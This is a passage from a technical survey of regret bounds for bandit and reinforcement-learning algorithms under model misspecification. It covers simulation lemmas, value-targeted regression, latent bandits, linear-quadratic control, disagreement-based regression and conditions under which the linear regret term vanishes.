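Despite the quadratic term, the loss in ordinary reward is still proportional to the misspecification error ζ. In a bandit with A actions and a uniform reference policy, the penalty can reduce ordinary reward by up to log A/η per round. Adding the misspecification term gives log A/η + ηζ², which is smallest at η = √(log A)/ζ, where it equals 2ζ√(log A).

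The calculation also casts doubt on the printed bound, because the result has no factor of √d. The hidden-action argument shows that with enough actions, every learner can lose about ζ√(d/(8 log A)) per round, which exceeds the calculated 2ζ√(log A) when d is much larger than (log A)². The likely cause is the paper's exploration radius, which grows only logarithmically, whereas LinUCB's radius needs an additional √k·ζ to account for deviations. With that addition, the misspecification term for linear classes becomes η·d·T·ζ², and the same conversion gives 2ζ√(d log A), which agrees with the lower bound. In the example with 50 features, this would raise the loss from 0.1η to about 5η per episode.

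## Bounds for learned models of the environment's dynamics

Appel and Kosoy object that most work with a linear term covers only the model-free setting. Their own robust models describe outcomes rather than values, as do the models many engineers use, for instance when they train a simulator of a robot and plan inside it. The bounds for LSVI-UCB and ELEANOR do not cover that practice because both algorithms learn value functions, even though the error condition for LSVI-UCB concerns transitions. Bounds for learned dynamics exist, but they are fewer and require restrictive conditions.

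### Why values are easier to approximate

A transition model has to give the probability of every possible next state. A learner that already has a value function for the next step needs only the expected value of the next state, which is one number per state and action. Suppose an action can lead to 1,000 different states. Estimating the whole distribution to within 0.05 in total variation takes on the order of 1,000/0.05² = 400,000 observations. If values lie between 0 and 1, estimating the expected value to within 0.05 takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400. The actual advantage is smaller, because the learner doesn't know the right value function in advance and needs estimates that are accurate for every value function it might plan with.

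Much of what a transition model describes may also be irrelevant to the task. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television in the background showing static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the observations badly but can still predict the value of every policy exactly.

The same difference appears in regret bounds based on the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which measures the best available trade-off between losing reward now and learning which model is correct. Foster, Golowich and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, start from an earlier bound of the form

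Reg(T) ≤ DEC(γ)·T + γ·Est

Here γ sets the weight on information, and Est is the total error of the learner's model estimates. The earlier work measures this error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares whole outcome distributions. In reinforcement learning the outcome includes the states visited, so the learner has to estimate transition probabilities. The resulting error can be prohibitively large even in problems where value-based methods succeed.

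The 2023 paper replaces the Hellinger distance with a measure based on the error in one backward planning step and biases the estimates towards high optimal values, so the learner only has to estimate value functions. The bias does not help with the Hellinger distance, because that distance is symmetric. All these bounds assume realizability, so they contain no linear term for a misspecified class, though they do explain why estimating a model leads to higher regret than estimating value functions.

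### From transition error to lost reward

Suppose a learner already has a model whose transition distributions are within ζ of the true ones in total variation at every state and action. Its rewards are exact and lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, let V_t be the true value from step t onwards and V̂_t the value in the model. Both include the same immediate reward, so the difference comes only from the next state:

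V_t(s) − V̂_t(s) = E_P[V_{t+1} − V̂_{t+1}] + (E_P − E_P̂)[V̂_{t+1}]

The first term averages the next step's error over the true next states, so it is no larger than the largest of those errors. The second is the new error from using the wrong distribution. Since V̂_{t+1} lies between 0 and H − t, this new error is at most (H − t)ζ < Hζ. Over H steps, the error in each policy's value is therefore at most H²ζ.

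As with the nearest model in a bandit, acting on the model at most doubles this error, so the chosen policy loses at most 2H²ζ per episode. For H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, that is 2 out of a possible 10. Summing the exact terms (H − t)ζ gives H(H − 1)ζ/2 instead of H²ζ, which lowers the per-episode bound in this example to 0.9. If the learner follows this policy in all K episodes, its regret is at most 2H²ζK. The bound has no factor of d because the learner does not have to estimate anything.

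Researchers call this kind of result a simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual version is far too pessimistic for long horizons. With 100 steps and ζ = 0.05, the sum above is 247.5, although no episode is worth more than 100. The sum counts a fresh error of ζ at every step, even after the errors add up to more than the whole probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the state distributions in the model and in the environment. At least a share 1 − ζ of it survives each step, so the value error is at most

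Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} [1 − (1 − ζ)^t]

which is about 80 in this case. An environment that always stays in a state with reward 1 attains the bound if the model moves to a worthless state with probability ζ at each step and stays there. For H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the refinement barely matters, lowering the value error from 0.45 to 0.44.

### Finding the model

The calculation does not show how a learner would find such a model. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which selects the candidate that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proves that if the class contains the true model, a likelihood-based algorithm learns a model close to it in Hellinger distance, and therefore in total variation. If the class does not contain the true model, maximum likelihood may not select the candidate with the smallest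 worst-case error.

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distributions. Like least squares in the regression example of Amortila and colleagues, it can therefore select a candidate that is exact on 99% of the data and badly wrong on the rest, instead of one with a small error everywhere.

When candidates are ranked by likelihood, a rare event can lead to poor predictions throughout the data. A candidate that gives probability zero to an event of true probability 0.001, and is otherwise correct, is within 0.001 of the truth in total variation. Once the event occurs, the candidate's likelihood is zero, and it ranks below any candidate that gives the observed data positive probability, even one with an error of 0.3.

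Planning makes errors in a learned model more harmful because it searches for policies with high predicted reward, including policies that exploit those errors. The second simulation lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accounts for part of this risk, with one term for the model's error and another for the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data.

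Dann and colleagues propose choosing the model that minimises the largest gap, over all policies, between predicted and true value. In their analysis, an adversary picks a policy in each round and the learner responds with a transition model, which it updates by likelihood. The average value gap is at most of order

√(D_KL + R/T)/(1 − γ)^{3/2}

where γ is now the discount factor. D_KL is the best single candidate's average divergence on the states these policies visit, and R is the learner's regret in likelihood. More rounds reduce R/T but not D_KL, so a wrong class leaves a permanent gap. This is a bound on errors in predicted value, however, and it does not by itself limit the reward lost by a learner that chooses its own policies.

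### Value-targeted regression

Another approach is to judge a transition model by the values it predicts. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this value-aware approach to Farahmand and colleagues, who in 2017 proposed a loss that is small when a model and the true dynamics give similar expectations for a whole class of value functions. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, developed an online algorithm on the same principle. The learner knows the rewards and has a class of transition models, such as weighted mixtures of d known models. In each episode it does the following:

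1. Among the candidates consistent with past data, choose the one with the highest optimal value and compute its best policy.
2. Play that policy, and after each step record the value that the current value function assigns to the state reached.
3. Find the candidate whose expected next-state values best fit all the recorded values by least squares.
4. Keep every candidate whose predictions of these values differ from the fitted one's by a total squared amount of at most β.

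If the true dynamics are a mixture of the d models, the regret is of order d√(H³T), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of single steps. The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions.

The master's thesis *Towards Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Ayoub, 2021) extends the guarantee to classes that do not contain the true model. The distance ζ is the largest total variation error of some candidate model over all states and actions. Over K episodes, the bound gains a linear term H²ζK, which has the same form as the planning calculation. The theorem also adds 8H³ζ²k to β in episode k so that the algorithm does not discard the good candidate. Since β enters the regret bound through 4√(dβK(H − 1)), this adds a second linear term of order √d·H²ζK. In this general bound, d is the eluder dimension, which for mixtures is roughly the number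 of models, up to logarithmic factors.

With d = 50, H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the second term is 7.1 per episode if we ignore constants, or 71% of the largest possible reward, the same share as for ELEANOR. With the theorem's constants, it is about 76 per episode, which exceeds the largest possible reward, so the bound guarantees nothing at this error level. The designer also has to know ζ to set β, and step 1 is computationally intractable for general classes.

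Ayoub's experiments show the benefit of fitting values. In an environment with 11 states, only the first of two actions affects the reward. Value-targeted regression learned a poor model of the transitions but soon found a good policy, while an optimistic algorithm that fitted next-state frequencies kept exploring irrelevant transitions. Value-targeted regression did badly when random exploration replaced its optimistic choice of model. These tests used model classes that contain the true model, so they provide no evidence about the size of the linear term.

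Sampling next states from the model can introduce another error. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) studies a family of losses that includes MuZero's and proves that the sample-based versions are uncalibrated for stochastic models, so minimising them can lead to the wrong model even when the class contains a correct one. The squared difference between two random values includes the variance of both, so minimising it favours models that are less random than the environment. The regression of Ayoub and colleagues avoids this by computing each candidate model's expected value exactly.

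### Latent bandits with an imperfect offline model

The linear term is much smaller when the learner only has to choose among a few complete models. *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) considers a recommender whose users each belong to one of S types. Past data supply a reward model for each type, and the learner must identify the current user's type. With probability at least 1 − δ, the models' average rewards are within ε of the true values for every action, context and type.

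The algorithm keeps a list of types that are consistent with the rewards so far and plays the action with the highest predicted reward under any of them. Before checking a type, it subtracts ε from each predicted reward, so that the model's error does not eliminate the true type. For rewards with noise level σ, its regret is at most

2εT + δT + 2σ√(6ST log T) + 3S

For the recommender with ε = 0.01, the first term is 0.02 per round, compared with 0.07 for the linear model with 50 features. The factor √d disappears because the offline model already predicts the reward of every item for each type, so the learner does not extrapolate from a few items to the rest. However, a user who fits none of the types can make ε large, and the loss per round rises with it.

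In experiments with ten actions, five types and errors of standard deviation 0.05 in the offline model's rewards, algorithms that used the model did much better than standard bandit algorithms without it. When the standard deviation was 0.2, the algorithms that treated the model as exact did worse than the standard ones in the worst tenth of runs. Subtracting ε made no visible difference. The best method with large errors was a version of Thompson sampling that draws both a type and a reward model from the distribution of plausible ones. It also achieved the highest ratings on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings.

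This result only partly answers Appel and Kosoy because the learner models the environment's rewards, not its dynamics. A user's type stays fixed, and no action changes the state.

### Linear control with a misspecified basis

Control theory supplies a result in which the actions do affect later states. Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, study systems of the form

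x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + noise

where x is the state and u the control input. The cost is quadratic in both, and regret is the total cost minus T times the lowest achievable average cost. The learner doesn't know the matrices A and B. It has a set of basis matrices, for example from earlier data on related systems, and estimates only their weights. The distance D measures the angle between the space spanned by this basis and the one spanned by the true basis, on a scale from 0 to 1.

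The algorithm fits the weights by least squares to the observed next states, computes the controller that would be optimal for the fitted system, and uses it for a period twice as long as the last. If the state or the controller becomes too large, it returns permanently to a controller known to be stable. Up to constants that depend on the system, there are two regret bounds:

- **With added exploration noise:** log²T + √(mpT)·log T + √D·T, where m is the number of weights and p the number of control inputs. The root in the last term covers D only.
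- **Without added noise:** log²T + D²T, if the system's own noise reveals all the weights under both the initial and the optimal controller.

For D = 0.01, the coefficients of the linear term are 0.1 and 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. The second is so small because cost is flat near the optimal controller, so a small error in the fitted matrices raises cost only by about the square of the error. The first is larger because the learner needs extra noise to identify some weights. The theorem sets the variance of that noise to at least √D, and cost rises in proportion to the variance.

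The assumptions are strict. The true system must be linear, and the learner must start with a stabilising controller. The first theorem also requires D to be at most ε²/(4β²), where ε is at most 1/2,916 and β is a problem-dependent factor. Even with β = 1, D can be at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Lee and colleagues tested much larger distances on a simulated cart that balances a pole. With added exploration and D = 0.01, regret stayed below that of learning A and B from scratch for the whole run of about 80,000 steps. With D = 0.05, regret soon exceeded that of learning from scratch. Without added exploration, distances of 0.10 to 0.20 gave much lower regret at first but higher regret in the long run. A basis learned from five related carts had a distance of 0.20 and followed the same pattern. An imperfect model can therefore be useful for a short task even if the linear term in its regret eventually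 makes it worse than learning from scratch.

### How far the criticism holds

The criticism is fair for most of the literature. Papers on value functions often add a linear term as a short extension. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Surprise Bound* (2023) does so by changing only one parameter setting, as does *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021), whose linear term grows with the square root of the error. For model-based methods, Ayoub covers general classes of transition models, and *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses both value-based and model-based methods under a local error condition.

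The gap is wider when simulators are trained as engineers usually train them, by fitting next states with likelihood or squared error. Ayoub's theorem does not apply here because its algorithm selects models by their predicted values. Lee and colleagues do fit next states, but only for linear systems very close to the assumed basis. For general dynamics, the 2H²ζ calculation limits the loss once a good model has been found, but a likelihood fit to a misspecified class may not find one.

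## Checking uniform approximation and measuring error where the learner goes

Most of the bounds so far use a uniform error, so the worst state and action determine the linear term. Appel and Kosoy object that realistic approximations are often inaccurate outside particular regions. In one of their examples, fixed probability distributions describe a household robot's movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well, but not the people around it, who may also react to what the robot did earlier. Such a model can be accurate while the robot works alone and badly wrong once someone enters the room. Its uniform error is the larger of these two errors, even if people rarely come in, and it also takes into account states that the robot never reaches.

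Adding features lowers the uniform error but does not always improve the bound. *Finite Sample Bounds for Non-Parametric Regression* (2024) describes this problem for Fourier series, which approximate a function by a sum of N waves. The error of the best approximation tends to zero as N grows, but its product with √N may not. For example, if increasing the number of features d from 50 to 5,000 halves the error ε from 0.01 to 0.005, ε√d rises from 0.07 to 0.35. Avoiding the √d factor requires an argument specific to the features used, because the lower bound rules out any argument that holds for all feature sets.

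### A rare region with a large error

Suppose a linear bandit has d = 50 features and rewards between 0 and 1. Its best linear model is off by 0.005 on 99.9% of visits and by 0.5 on the remaining 0.1%. The uniform error is 0.5, so the linear term is 0.5 × √50 ≈ 3.5 per round, which is more than any learner can lose. A bound that permits averaging would use the root-mean-square error instead:

√(0.999 × 0.005² + 0.001 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.017

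The linear term is then about 0.12 per round, compared with 0.035 without the rare region. The region gets only one visit in a thousand, but it more than triples the term because squaring gives large errors extra weight. It contributes 91% of the mean squared error but only 9% of the mean absolute error of 0.0055.

These figures assume that the learner visits the region in 0.1% of rounds. That share depends on the learner's own choices, and an optimistic learner prefers actions with high predictions. If the model overrates the rewards in the region by 0.5, the learner will go there more often, and the linear term rises quickly:

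| Share of visits in the region | Root-mean-square error | Linear term per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.050 | 0.36 |
| 8% | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 3.5 |

At 8%, the bound no longer guarantees anything. The learner observes that rewards are lower than predicted and refits its model, but when the model class is misspecified, improving the fit in one region can worsen it elsewhere.

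If the model underrates the region instead, the learner stays away, and its average error falls to 0.005. But the region may contain the best action, worth 0.5 more than the model predicts. The learner can then lose about 0.5 in every round while its average error stays small. A small average error over the learner's own visits therefore doesn't guarantee low regret unless the error is also small where the best policy goes.

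### Averaging over rounds

In their contextual bandit bound, Foster and colleagues average over rounds but take the worst available action in each round. For contexts x₁, …, x_T and action sets A₁, …, A_T, their error is

ε_T = min over f of √( (1/T) Σₜ max over a in Aₜ of (f(xₜ, a) − μ(xₜ, a))² )

where μ is the true average reward. The linear term is ε_T√d·T. The contexts and action sets do not depend on what the learner does, so its choices cannot change this average. The proof of Foster and colleagues shows why the worst action matters. In each round it replaces two true rewards with the model's predictions, one for the action played and one for the best action available. Either replacement can cost as much as the largest error in that round.

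How much averaging helps depends on where the errors are. If the model fails for 0.1% of users, whatever is recommended to them, ε_T is about 0.017 and the linear term is 0.12 per round. If it fails for 0.1% of items and every item is available in every round, the worst error is 0.5 in every round and averaging doesn't help. If the site instead offers 20 randomly chosen items per round, about 2% of rounds include a badly modelled item, so ε_T is 0.07 and the linear term is 0.50 per round.

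The same average covers tampered feedback. Foster and colleagues note that if an attacker who plans in advance corrupts C of the T rounds, ε_T is at most √(C/T). For 5,000 corrupted rounds out of five million, the bound is 0.032, which gives a linear term of 0.22 per round. Methods designed for corruption typically add a total loss of order C, or 0.001 per round here, though researchers first developed them for bandits without contexts.

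### Averaging over the states that policies reach

In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions also determine which states it reaches. In *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Yang average the error over the states and actions that a policy visits, then take the largest average across policies. Earlier work had shown that policy-based methods, which evaluate each new policy by running it, are robust to such local errors, but these methods need on the order of 1/α³ samples to reach an error of α. Li and Yang prove that value-based and model-based methods, which need on the order of 1/α², can be equally robust.

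For their value-based method, the local error ζ is a number such that, for every next-step value function V, the class contains a function f with

sup over π of E_π |f(s, a) − (r(s, a) + E[V(s′)])|^β ≤ ζ^β, for β = 1, 2, 3 and 4

The outer expectation is over the states and actions that policy π visits, averaged over the steps of the episode. The condition for the model-based method is similar but only has to cover value functions that are optimal under some candidate model. In both cases the error can be large at some states, as long as no policy visits them often.

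Up to logarithmic factors, the regret over K episodes is of order

poly(dH)·(√K + K·ζ)

where d is the eluder dimension. In the linear term, ζ has a coefficient of √(dH³) per episode for the value-based method and √d·H for the model-based one. With d = 50 and H = 10, these coefficients are 224 and 71, while an episode is worth at most 10. Ignoring constants, the bounds are therefore informative only if ζ is below 0.045 and 0.14 respectively. For linear features, the linear term is dH²ζK, the same as for LSVI-UCB but with the local error in place of the uniform one.

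The proof differs from the uniform case in two ways. First, Li and Yang use the actual deviations at the visited states, whose squares add up to about kζ², instead of the worst-case length √k·ε from the LinUCB proof. Second, the algorithm is not optimistic everywhere, because the model's prediction plus the bonus can be lower than the true value where the model is badly wrong. It only needs to be optimistic on average along the path of the optimal policy. To prove this, Li and Yang imagine that the optimal policy also plays every episode and records the states it visits, though the learner never sees these extra data.

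Bounding the fourth moment is much stricter than bounding the root-mean-square error. In the rare-region example, ζ must be at least (0.001 × 0.5⁴)^(1/4) ≈ 0.09, more than five times the root-mean-square error. The linear term is then about 6.3 per episode for the model-based method and 20 for the value-based one, again out of 10. Li and Yang call the fourth-moment condition minor because a bounded error with a bounded mean also has bounded higher moments. But the theorem requires those moments to be below powers of ζ, which here makes ζ 16 times the mean error.

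Taking the worst policy is stricter still, because the 0.1% has to be the largest share of time that any policy spends in the region. If some policy can enter the region and stay there, ζ is close to 0.5, even if no sensible policy would. For ζ to be 0.01, no policy can spend more than about one step in 6.7 million there. The local error therefore excludes states that are almost impossible to reach, but it still includes reachable states that a good policy would avoid.

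Both methods need ζ to set their exploration bonus. When ζ is unknown, Li and Yang run the algorithm in epochs with guesses of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, where the epoch with guess 2⁻ⁱ lasts 4ⁱ episodes. While the guess is at least as large as ζ, the average reward differs from the optimum by at most a constant times the guess, so successive epochs have similar averages. If two successive averages differ by more than a fixed multiple of the current guess, the guess is too small. The learner then plays a policy chosen at random from the previous epoch in each remaining episode.

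The regret has the same order as with a known ζ if every episode starts in the same state. But the switch is permanent and can come early. With ζ = 0.09, the first guess that is too small is 1/16, so the learner may stop learning after 341 episodes.

### How least squares selects the wrong model

Designers often fit a model to data from one policy and then use that model to choose another policy. Least squares can amplify the error in this setting even if the model class contains a model that is accurate everywhere, as in the earlier regression example from Amortila and colleagues.

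Suppose the class contains the model from the rare-region example and a second model that is off by 0.02 everywhere. The second model would give a linear term of 0.02 × √50 ≈ 0.14. But its mean squared error on the existing data is 0.0004, compared with 0.000275 for the first, so least squares selects the first model even with unlimited data. If the new policy spends all its time in the rare region, the first model's mean squared error rises to 0.25, 625 times the second model's.

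The density ratio C limits this effect. It is 1,000 here, because the region's share of visits rises from 0.1% to 100%. No case gets more than C times its old weight, and squared errors are never negative, so the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of C. With unlimited data, least squares does at least as well on the training data as a model within ε of the truth everywhere, so its mean squared error after the change is at most Cε². In the earlier regression example, where C was 100, the error almost reached this limit.

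Other standard methods have similar problems. Giving more weight to cases that will become common requires knowing the new distribution. Averaging candidates does not help enough, because in the worst case the best-fitting mixture of two candidates weights them equally, and its squared error still grows in proportion to C.

Minimising the largest residual can fail because of noise. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the true average is 1/4. The correct prediction, 1/4, has a largest residual of 3/4, while a prediction of 1/2 has a largest residual of 1/2, so the method selects 1/2.

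### Comparing models only where they disagree

Amortila and colleagues call their remedy, already outlined for the regression example, disagreement-based regression. It needs no information about the new distribution. From n observations (xᵢ, yᵢ), it selects the candidate f that minimises

max over g of (1/n) Σᵢ 1{|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ}·[ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ]

with τ = 3ε. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the two predictions differ by at least τ and 0 otherwise. The proof works as follows:

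1. Let g* be a candidate within ε of the truth everywhere. Where another candidate f differs from g* by at least 3ε, f is at least 2ε from the truth. Apart from noise, every case that counts therefore favours g*.
2. The learner does not know which candidate is g*, so it compares each one with all the others. Apart from noise, g* never loses a comparison, so its maximum is close to zero. The selected candidate's maximum is no higher, which means that it does almost as well as g* where the two clearly disagree.
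3. Since each clear disagreement counts against the selected candidate, such disagreements can make up only a small share of the training distribution, and this share shrinks with more data. Everywhere else, the selected candidate is within 4ε of the truth.

In the example, ε is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.06. The two models differ by at most 0.025 outside the rare region and by at least 0.48 inside it. The difference therefore exceeds the threshold only in the rare region, where the second model is clearly better.

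Under the new distribution, the mean squared error is at most 17ε² plus a term of order C·log|F|/n, where |F| is the number of candidates. With two candidates, C = 1,000 and a failure probability of 5%, it takes about 34 million observations, using the proof's constants, for the second term to become as small as the first. In practice, a few dozen observations from the region, or a few tens of thousands overall, would usually be enough to tell apart two models that differ by 0.5.

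The theorem assumes a finite class, bounded rewards and predictions, a bounded density ratio, and average rewards that stay the same for each case. Amortila and colleagues also give a version that does not require the designer to know ε. It tries a series of thresholds, each twice the last, finds the lowest one where some candidate passes at that threshold and all higher ones, and returns such a candidate. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the objective is neither smooth nor convex and the method appears intractable for large classes.

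Disagreement-based regression still relies on the uniform error. If the class contains only the model with the rare region, ε is 0.5 and the guarantee is vacuous. No method that must return a member of the class could do better, since the class has only one member. For such methods, amplification is unavoidable if the designer assumes only a small average error on the training data.

The same regression method also improves some bounds for reinforcement learning. GOLF is an optimistic algorithm that considers all value functions consistent with past data. When it uses disagreement-based regression and the total reward per episode is at most 1, its regret over K episodes is of order

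εHK + H√(C_cov·K)

up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the uniform error of one backward planning step. The coverability C_cov is the smallest density ratio that a single distribution over states and actions at each step can achieve against all policies. For H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the linear term is 0.1 per episode, compared with 0.71 for ELEANOR with 50 features, ignoring constants in both. In the hidden-action problem, C_cov equals the number of actions A, so the learning term grows like √(AK), as it would for a learner that ignored the features.

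When a fixed dataset covers every policy's visits to within a density ratio of C, disagreement-based regression removes a factor of √C from the misspecification term, or about 32 when C = 1,000. If the data cover only the relevant feature directions, amplification of the misspecification error is unavoidable. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) cites results in which the factor multiplying the error is arbitrarily large even when evaluating a single policy from another policy's data.

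### What a designer can measure

Held-out data, which the designer did not use to fit the model, can reveal some of these errors. The overall mean squared residual is a poor guide because it includes the noise variance as well as the squared approximation error. With rewards of 0 or 1, the noise variance can be 0.25, while the rare-region model's mean squared approximation error is 0.000275.

Averaging the signed residuals within groups of similar cases works better, because the noise averages out. The average of 100 residuals has a standard error of at most 0.05, so an error of 0.5 in one group is obvious. Detecting an error of 0.005 at two standard errors can take about 40,000 observations per group.

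Errors of opposite sign within a group cancel, so the groups have to be narrow. Repeated observations of the same context and action avoid this problem. Their noise is independent, so the expected product of two residuals is the squared approximation error. Averaging these products over many pairs estimates the mean squared approximation error without including the noise variance.

This does not measure ε_T, because ε_T depends on the action with the largest error in each round, and the learner sees the reward of only one action. Foster and colleagues note that estimating either ε_T or the uniform error seems impossible without knowing the true average rewards.

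Residuals on newly visited states can show that the learner is moving into a region where the model fails. After each change of policy, the designer can compare the new rewards with the model's predictions from before refitting, looking separately at states and actions that were rare in earlier data. Rewards well below the predictions suggest that the model overestimates rewards there. Some shortfall is normal even when the model class is correct, because the highest of many noisy predictions tends to be too high, but this part of the shortfall shrinks as data accumulate.

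This check misses actions that the model underrates, because the learner avoids them. The random choices suggested earlier for checking the bonus help here too. If the learner picks at random from a million items in 1% of five million rounds, about 50 of the 50,000 random picks fall in a region of 1,000 items, which is enough to detect an average error of 0.5 across the region. However, any particular item has only about a 5% chance of appearing among those random picks.

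No finite sample can certify a uniform bound unless it covers every state and action or the designer makes further assumptions. If an action does not appear in the data, a change in its true reward changes the uniform error but not the data, so no test on the data can detect the change.

Checking a sample can only bound how often large errors occur. Suppose the designer checks 5,000 independent cases under the current policy, with so little noise that any large error would be visible, and finds none. Then, with 95% confidence, large errors occur in fewer than about 0.06% of cases under that policy. Those errors could still be any size, and a new policy with a density ratio of 1,000 could encounter them in 60% of cases. Similarly, the guarantee for disagreement-based regression bounds how often the error exceeds 4ε on the training distribution, but not how large it can be.

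Under assumptions about the form of the true function, a bound on the average error can give a bound on the largest error. *Some New Asymptotic Theory for Least Squares Series* (2012) studies the Lebesgue factor, the ratio of the largest error to the root-mean-square error when least squares fits a sum of standard functions. In the rare-region example this ratio is 30. For some series the factor grows at most logarithmically with the number of terms. For Legendre polynomials it can be large in general, though well behaved for certain classes of true functions. To use such a result, the designer must know that the true function is in a suitable class, and a finite sample cannot establish that either.

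## Conditions under which the linear term disappears

As the two-action problem with swapped rewards showed, a wrong model can still lead to the right action, so the worst-case lower bound does not apply to every environment. Several papers state conditions under which regret grows only like √T or stops growing. Most of these compare the model's error with the suboptimality gaps.

### Wrong values in the right order

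Suppose three actions have a single feature, with values 3, 2 and 1, and their true average rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The nearest linear function has θ = 0.3 and predicts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Its predictions for the second and third actions are off by 0.2, so ε = 0.2, which is twice the gap between the true rewards of the first two actions.

Without noise, a learner that measures only the first action estimates θ = 0.3, one that measures only the second estimates 0.4, and one that measures only the third estimates 0.1. Any mixture of measurements gives an estimate between 0.1 and 0.4. Every positive θ ranks the first action highest, so the learner picks the best action whatever data it has.

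The original two-action problem has the same error and gap, but its learner loses 0.1 in every round. So when the error exceeds the gap, these two numbers alone do not determine whether regret is linear.

### An error well below the smallest gap

An algorithm can avoid the linear term when the misspecification error ε is small enough relative to the suboptimality gap. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, define Δ as the smallest positive suboptimality gap of any action available in any round. If ε is below about Δ/√d, their algorithm's regret is of order d²/Δ with high probability, however long it runs.

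The algorithm, DS-OFUL, is LinUCB with one change. It adds a round to its regression data only if the width at the chosen action is at least Γ, a threshold of order Δ/√d. Up to constants and logarithms, the proof runs as follows:

1. Each stored round reduces the widths in its direction, so the learner stores at most about d/Γ² rounds.
2. Deviations in n stored rounds add at most √n·ε to the confidence radius. The added radius therefore stops growing at about ε√d/Γ, whereas in LinUCB it grows with the length of the run.
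3. In a round that the learner does not store, the width is below Γ. The loss is then at most of order √d·Γ + ε√d, which is below Δ for suitable constants.
4. No available action has a loss strictly between 0 and Δ, so the loss in these rounds is zero.

In the recommender with d = 50 and ε = 0.01, the condition requires a gap above about 0.07. With a gap of 0.1, the learner stores data from about 250,000 rounds. Its total regret is about 25,000, which averages 0.005 per round over five million rounds, compared with 0.09 from the general bound.

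These figures leave out large constants. The theorem requires 2ε√d·ι ≤ Δ, where ι is a logarithmic factor. With 50 features, feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, and rewards between 0 and 1, ι is about 220 even for a gap Δ of 1. The error ε would have to be below 0.0003, so the theorem does not cover the recommender at any gap.

DS-OFUL must be given Δ to set its threshold. Zhang and colleagues show that SupLinUCB, an older algorithm, achieves regret of the same order without being given Δ or ε. It keeps separate regressions for width thresholds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and at each level removes actions whose scores are clearly too low. Learning the coarser levels first makes its constants much larger.

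A simulation with 16 features and 100 actions shows this drawback. The error was 0.02 and the gap Δ was about 0.18, so Δ/√d was about 0.045. After 10,000 rounds, average regret was 236 for DS-OFUL with Γ = 0.05, 405 for ordinary LinUCB and 748 for SupLinUCB. DS-OFUL and SupLinUCB added no regret in the last 1,000 rounds, while LinUCB added about 5. With Γ = 0.13, DS-OFUL discarded data it needed, and its average regret rose to about 1,790, including 174 in the last 1,000 rounds.

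In a second experiment, the learner had to pick the cat from one cat photo and one dog photo, using 512 features from a neural network. The gap is 1, so Δ/√d is about 0.044. Keeping only the 3,791 of 25,000 photos that a linear model fitted closely enough gave an error of 0.01. SupLinUCB's regret also levelled off with an error of 0.1, which is above Δ/√d, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With an error of 0.5, DS-OFUL did worse at every threshold tested.

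The theorem's constant regret bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, not in expectation. A failed run can lose reward in every round, so failures can add as much as δT to the expected regret. Setting δ = 1/T reduces this term to a constant, but the bound on expected regret then grows like log T.

### Constant regret over episodes

*Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to episodes of H steps. Here ζ is the error in the transition distributions and rewards, as for LSVI-UCB, and Δ is the smallest positive gap at any state and step. If ζ is below about Δ/(√d·H²), the paper's algorithm, Cert-LSVI-UCB, has regret of order d³H⁵/Δ with high probability, regardless of the number of episodes. It does not require ζ or Δ as input.

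A gap is harder to use in this setting. Suppose a policy makes a mistake that loses 0.5, but only in a state it reaches once in 1,000 episodes. Its expected loss is 0.0005 per episode, which can be far below Δ although the policy is not optimal. Step 4 of the bandit proof therefore fails when applied to whole episodes. The proof for this setting instead bounds the number of mistakes at each step and shows that total regret is at most of the same order as the sum of the gaps incurred, plus H².

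Cert-LSVI-UCB also checks its own estimates. Like SupLinUCB, it refines its predictions level by level, and each level gives a range for the value of the current state. If a new range does not overlap the earlier ones, misspecification or unusual noise has corrupted an estimate, so the algorithm acts on the previous level and leaves the observation out of its regression data.

With d = 50, H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the condition requires a gap above about 7, although the total reward in an episode is at most 10. With a gap of 1, ζ would have to be below 0.0014, and the regret bound would be about 12.5 billion. That bound is uninformative until the learner has played more than a billion episodes.

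### Errors that grow with the gap

A single error limit for all actions ignores the fact that a learner can misjudge bad actions without consequence. Liu and colleagues therefore allow the error at each action to grow with its suboptimality gap, gap(x). They assume that some linear function satisfies

|θ·x − μ(x)| ≤ ρ·gap(x) at every action x, with ρ < 1

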